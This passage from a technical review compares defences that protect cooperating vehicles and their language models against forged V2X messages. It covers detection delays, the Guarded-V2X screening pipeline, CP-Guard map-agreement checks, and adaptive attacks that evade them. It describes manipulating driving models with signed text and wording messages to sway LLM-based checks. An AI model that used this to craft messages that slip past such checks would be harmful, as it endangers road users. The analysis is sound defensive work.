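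| GPT-4.1-mini | 14.48 | 0.73 s | 10 m |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 51.35 | 2.81 s | 39 m |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.32 | 0.98 s | 14 m |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.51 | 3.10 s | 43 m |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.65 | 0.74 s | 10 m |

A car that relied on its own driving model to detect attacks would detect very little. The best detector, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also almost the fastest, so more accurate detection did not always take longer. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may well detect more.

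None of them met the limit of 0.02 to 0.5 seconds that Gao and colleagues give for strict real-time use. The camera check was the slowest part with every model because it processes images. The delay adds to the time the driving model needs, and SafeCoop's driving scores include neither because the simulator waits for both to finish. Medam's limit for the fastest checks on conventional status messages is less than 10 milliseconds, about a seventieth of the shortest delay in the table.

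A small model trained only to detect attacks might be fast enough. Cui and colleagues substantially shortened the decision time of their cooperating cars by using a small model trained to drive, though it does not detect attacks.

### Screening text without checking the road

*Guarded-V2X*, proposed by Dewangan and Msahli in August 2026, is faster but has a narrower task. It protects language models that summarise roadside advisories or support human operators. Its designers exclude collision avoidance, assume that signatures already guarantee authentic messages, and leave jamming and replay to other defences. The system therefore addresses only attackers who try to manipulate the model with validly signed text.

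Fixed rules first check incoming text for suspicious phrases and disguised characters. A small classifier with 110 million parameters then estimates the risk. If the text passes, a larger model can consult only signed documents and must answer in a fixed format. A program checks the answer before anything acts on it. Several judges then vote on the proposed action. They receive only fields such as the type of action and the risk score, never the original text, so an attacker cannot address them directly.

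These steps took at most 118 milliseconds in 95% of cases. The classifier wrongly blocked 2.7% of harmless texts and missed 2.0% of malicious ones. The complete system accepted none of the 500 attacks that spread the manipulation over two turns of a conversation.

That last result is difficult to interpret because the paper gives inconsistent figures for unprotected models. It reports in one place that they accepted 0.6% of the same attacks, or 3 in 500, but the improvement it reports elsewhere implies that one of them accepted more than a third. If 0.6% is correct, an unprotected model would have about a 5% chance of accepting none of 500 attacks. The test data were also largely synthetic, and scripts generated the attacks by altering templates.

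Guarded-V2X is designed to catch commands, disguised text and attempts to misuse the model's tools. It has no camera, so a calmly worded report of a pedestrian who does not exist could pass every stage. A cooperating car would need to screen the text of messages and also check their claims against what its camera shows.

### Hazards that only the sender can see

The LANTERN tests suggested that a car relies most on messages about places it cannot see. The camera check cannot test those messages because it has no view of those places to compare them with.

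*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence for cars that share perception by exchanging neural features from LiDAR instead of sentences. The receiving car makes one map of its surroundings from its own sensors and another that includes the features from a group of partners. If the maps differ too much, it splits the group in half and tests each half, repeating this until it has isolated the malicious cars or found enough honest ones.

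For a single type of object, the measure of agreement is:

A = Σ pq / (Σ p + Σ q)

Here p is the probability in the car's own map that the object is in a particular cell, q is the same probability in the combined map, and the sums run over all cells. The full version combines several types of object and gives more weight to rare ones. The paper calls this measure a loss, although a high value means that the maps agree.

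Map accuracy was 40.45 out of 100 with honest partners and 37.09 for a car on its own. The strongest of three attacks reduced it to 14.34, and CP-Guard restored it to 39.34. These figures measure map quality, not how a car would drive with the map.

The result depends on how much agreement the car demands.

| Minimum agreement | Map accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 25.97 |
| 0.05 | 37.79 |
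| 0.08 | 39.34 |
| 0.12 | 37.99 |
| 0.15 | 37.52 |

If the minimum is too low, the car accepts malicious partners and sees worse than it would alone. Raising it too far makes the car reject honest partners as well, and the benefit of cooperation gradually disappears. By this table, it is safer to set the minimum too high, which lowers map accuracy by less than 2 points, than too low, which lowers it by 13. But map accuracy is measured over the whole scene, and a hidden pedestrian occupies only a few cells, so a strict car could reject a partner's warning about the pedestrian with hardly any change in its score.

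*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attack that places false objects where the victim sees poorly, so the victim has little basis for telling them from real objects reported by other cars. Its defence also checks whether objects move plausibly from frame to frame, as a real vehicle should. Against this attack, it improved detection accuracy by up to 34.69% over earlier defences. However, the paper assumes that the attacker does not manipulate delays, so the result does not show that the defence works against relay or replay.

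### Honest cars that look suspicious

When a car is the first to see a hazard, its warning conflicts with the majority of messages, with the receiving car's own description of the scene, and with what the sender itself reported a moment earlier. A false warning would produce the same conflicts. According to Medam, designers of V2X security have paid almost no attention to the risk that strict filtering suppresses a genuine emergency alert.

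False alarms also matter more on the road than in tests where half the messages are malicious. Suppose one message in 1,000 is malicious and a filter has the same error rates as the Guarded-V2X classifier. Out of 100,000 messages, the filter would correctly flag 98 and wrongly flag about 2,700. About one flag in 28 would be right, so excluding every flagged sender would mostly remove honest ones.

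SafeCoop's defence can also return the score instead of a yes-or-no verdict. A car could then slow down and look for an unconfirmed hazard rather than brake hard or discard the warning. Gao and colleagues do not report how well that would work.

### When false senders outnumber real ones

If forged vehicles form a majority, an honest car can look like the exception. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, so they compare each message with the ego vehicle's own message. Their scoring rule also gives honest cars some protection. An honest message that scores 5 for disagreeing with the majority and 1 on every other measure has an overall score of only 1.44, so the receiving car still accepts it. The forged vehicles benefit too, because agreeing with one another lowers their scores.

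The published test of the defence uses three forged vehicles, probably half of the senders. Gao and colleagues tried 10 and 20 forged vehicles only on cars without the defence, so they have not shown how well it works when a clear majority of senders are forged. CP-Guard avoids this problem because it compares partners with the car's own map, not with one another, but this makes it depend entirely on what the car itself can see.

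A car could also check whether each supposed sender exists. A vehicle that claims to be 20 metres ahead in the same lane should appear in the camera image. The SafeCoop paper says the camera check tests the objects described in a message, but does not mention looking for the sender.

### Attackers who adapt

An attacker who knows the checks can choose false reports that pass them. The clearest evidence again comes from shared perception. *Learning Mutual View Information Graph for Adaptive Adversarial Collaborative Perception* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared crude attacks that disturb the whole scene with attacks confined to a small area. CP-Guard stopped all of the crude attacks but fewer than half of the confined ones, because a small false object barely changes the overall agreement between two maps. For the same reason, PoseGuard examines only the objects that matter for the next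 decision.

A defence can help the attacker. In some systems, cars exchange maps of the areas they can see so that they can check one another's reports. An attacker with valid credentials also receives these maps and can use them to find places where no other car could contradict a report of a false object. Cars that describe their surroundings in sentences reveal similar information, but less precisely.

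*CP-uniGuard* (2025), a later version of CP-Guard, automatically adjusts how much agreement it requires. According to *CP-Guard+* (2025), another later version, earlier defences have to build a combined result before they can check it. CP-Guard+ instead trains a classifier to recognise malicious features directly. Tao and colleagues object that this requires examples of the attack in advance.

SafeCoop's defence has another weakness. Its checks are language models that read the attacker's text, so an attacker could word a message to influence the checks as well as the driving model. The attacks tested do not try this, and Gao and colleagues do not describe any attacker who revises a message after the defence flags it. The driving score of 51.27 under content spoofing therefore applies to an attacker who does not try to get past the checks.
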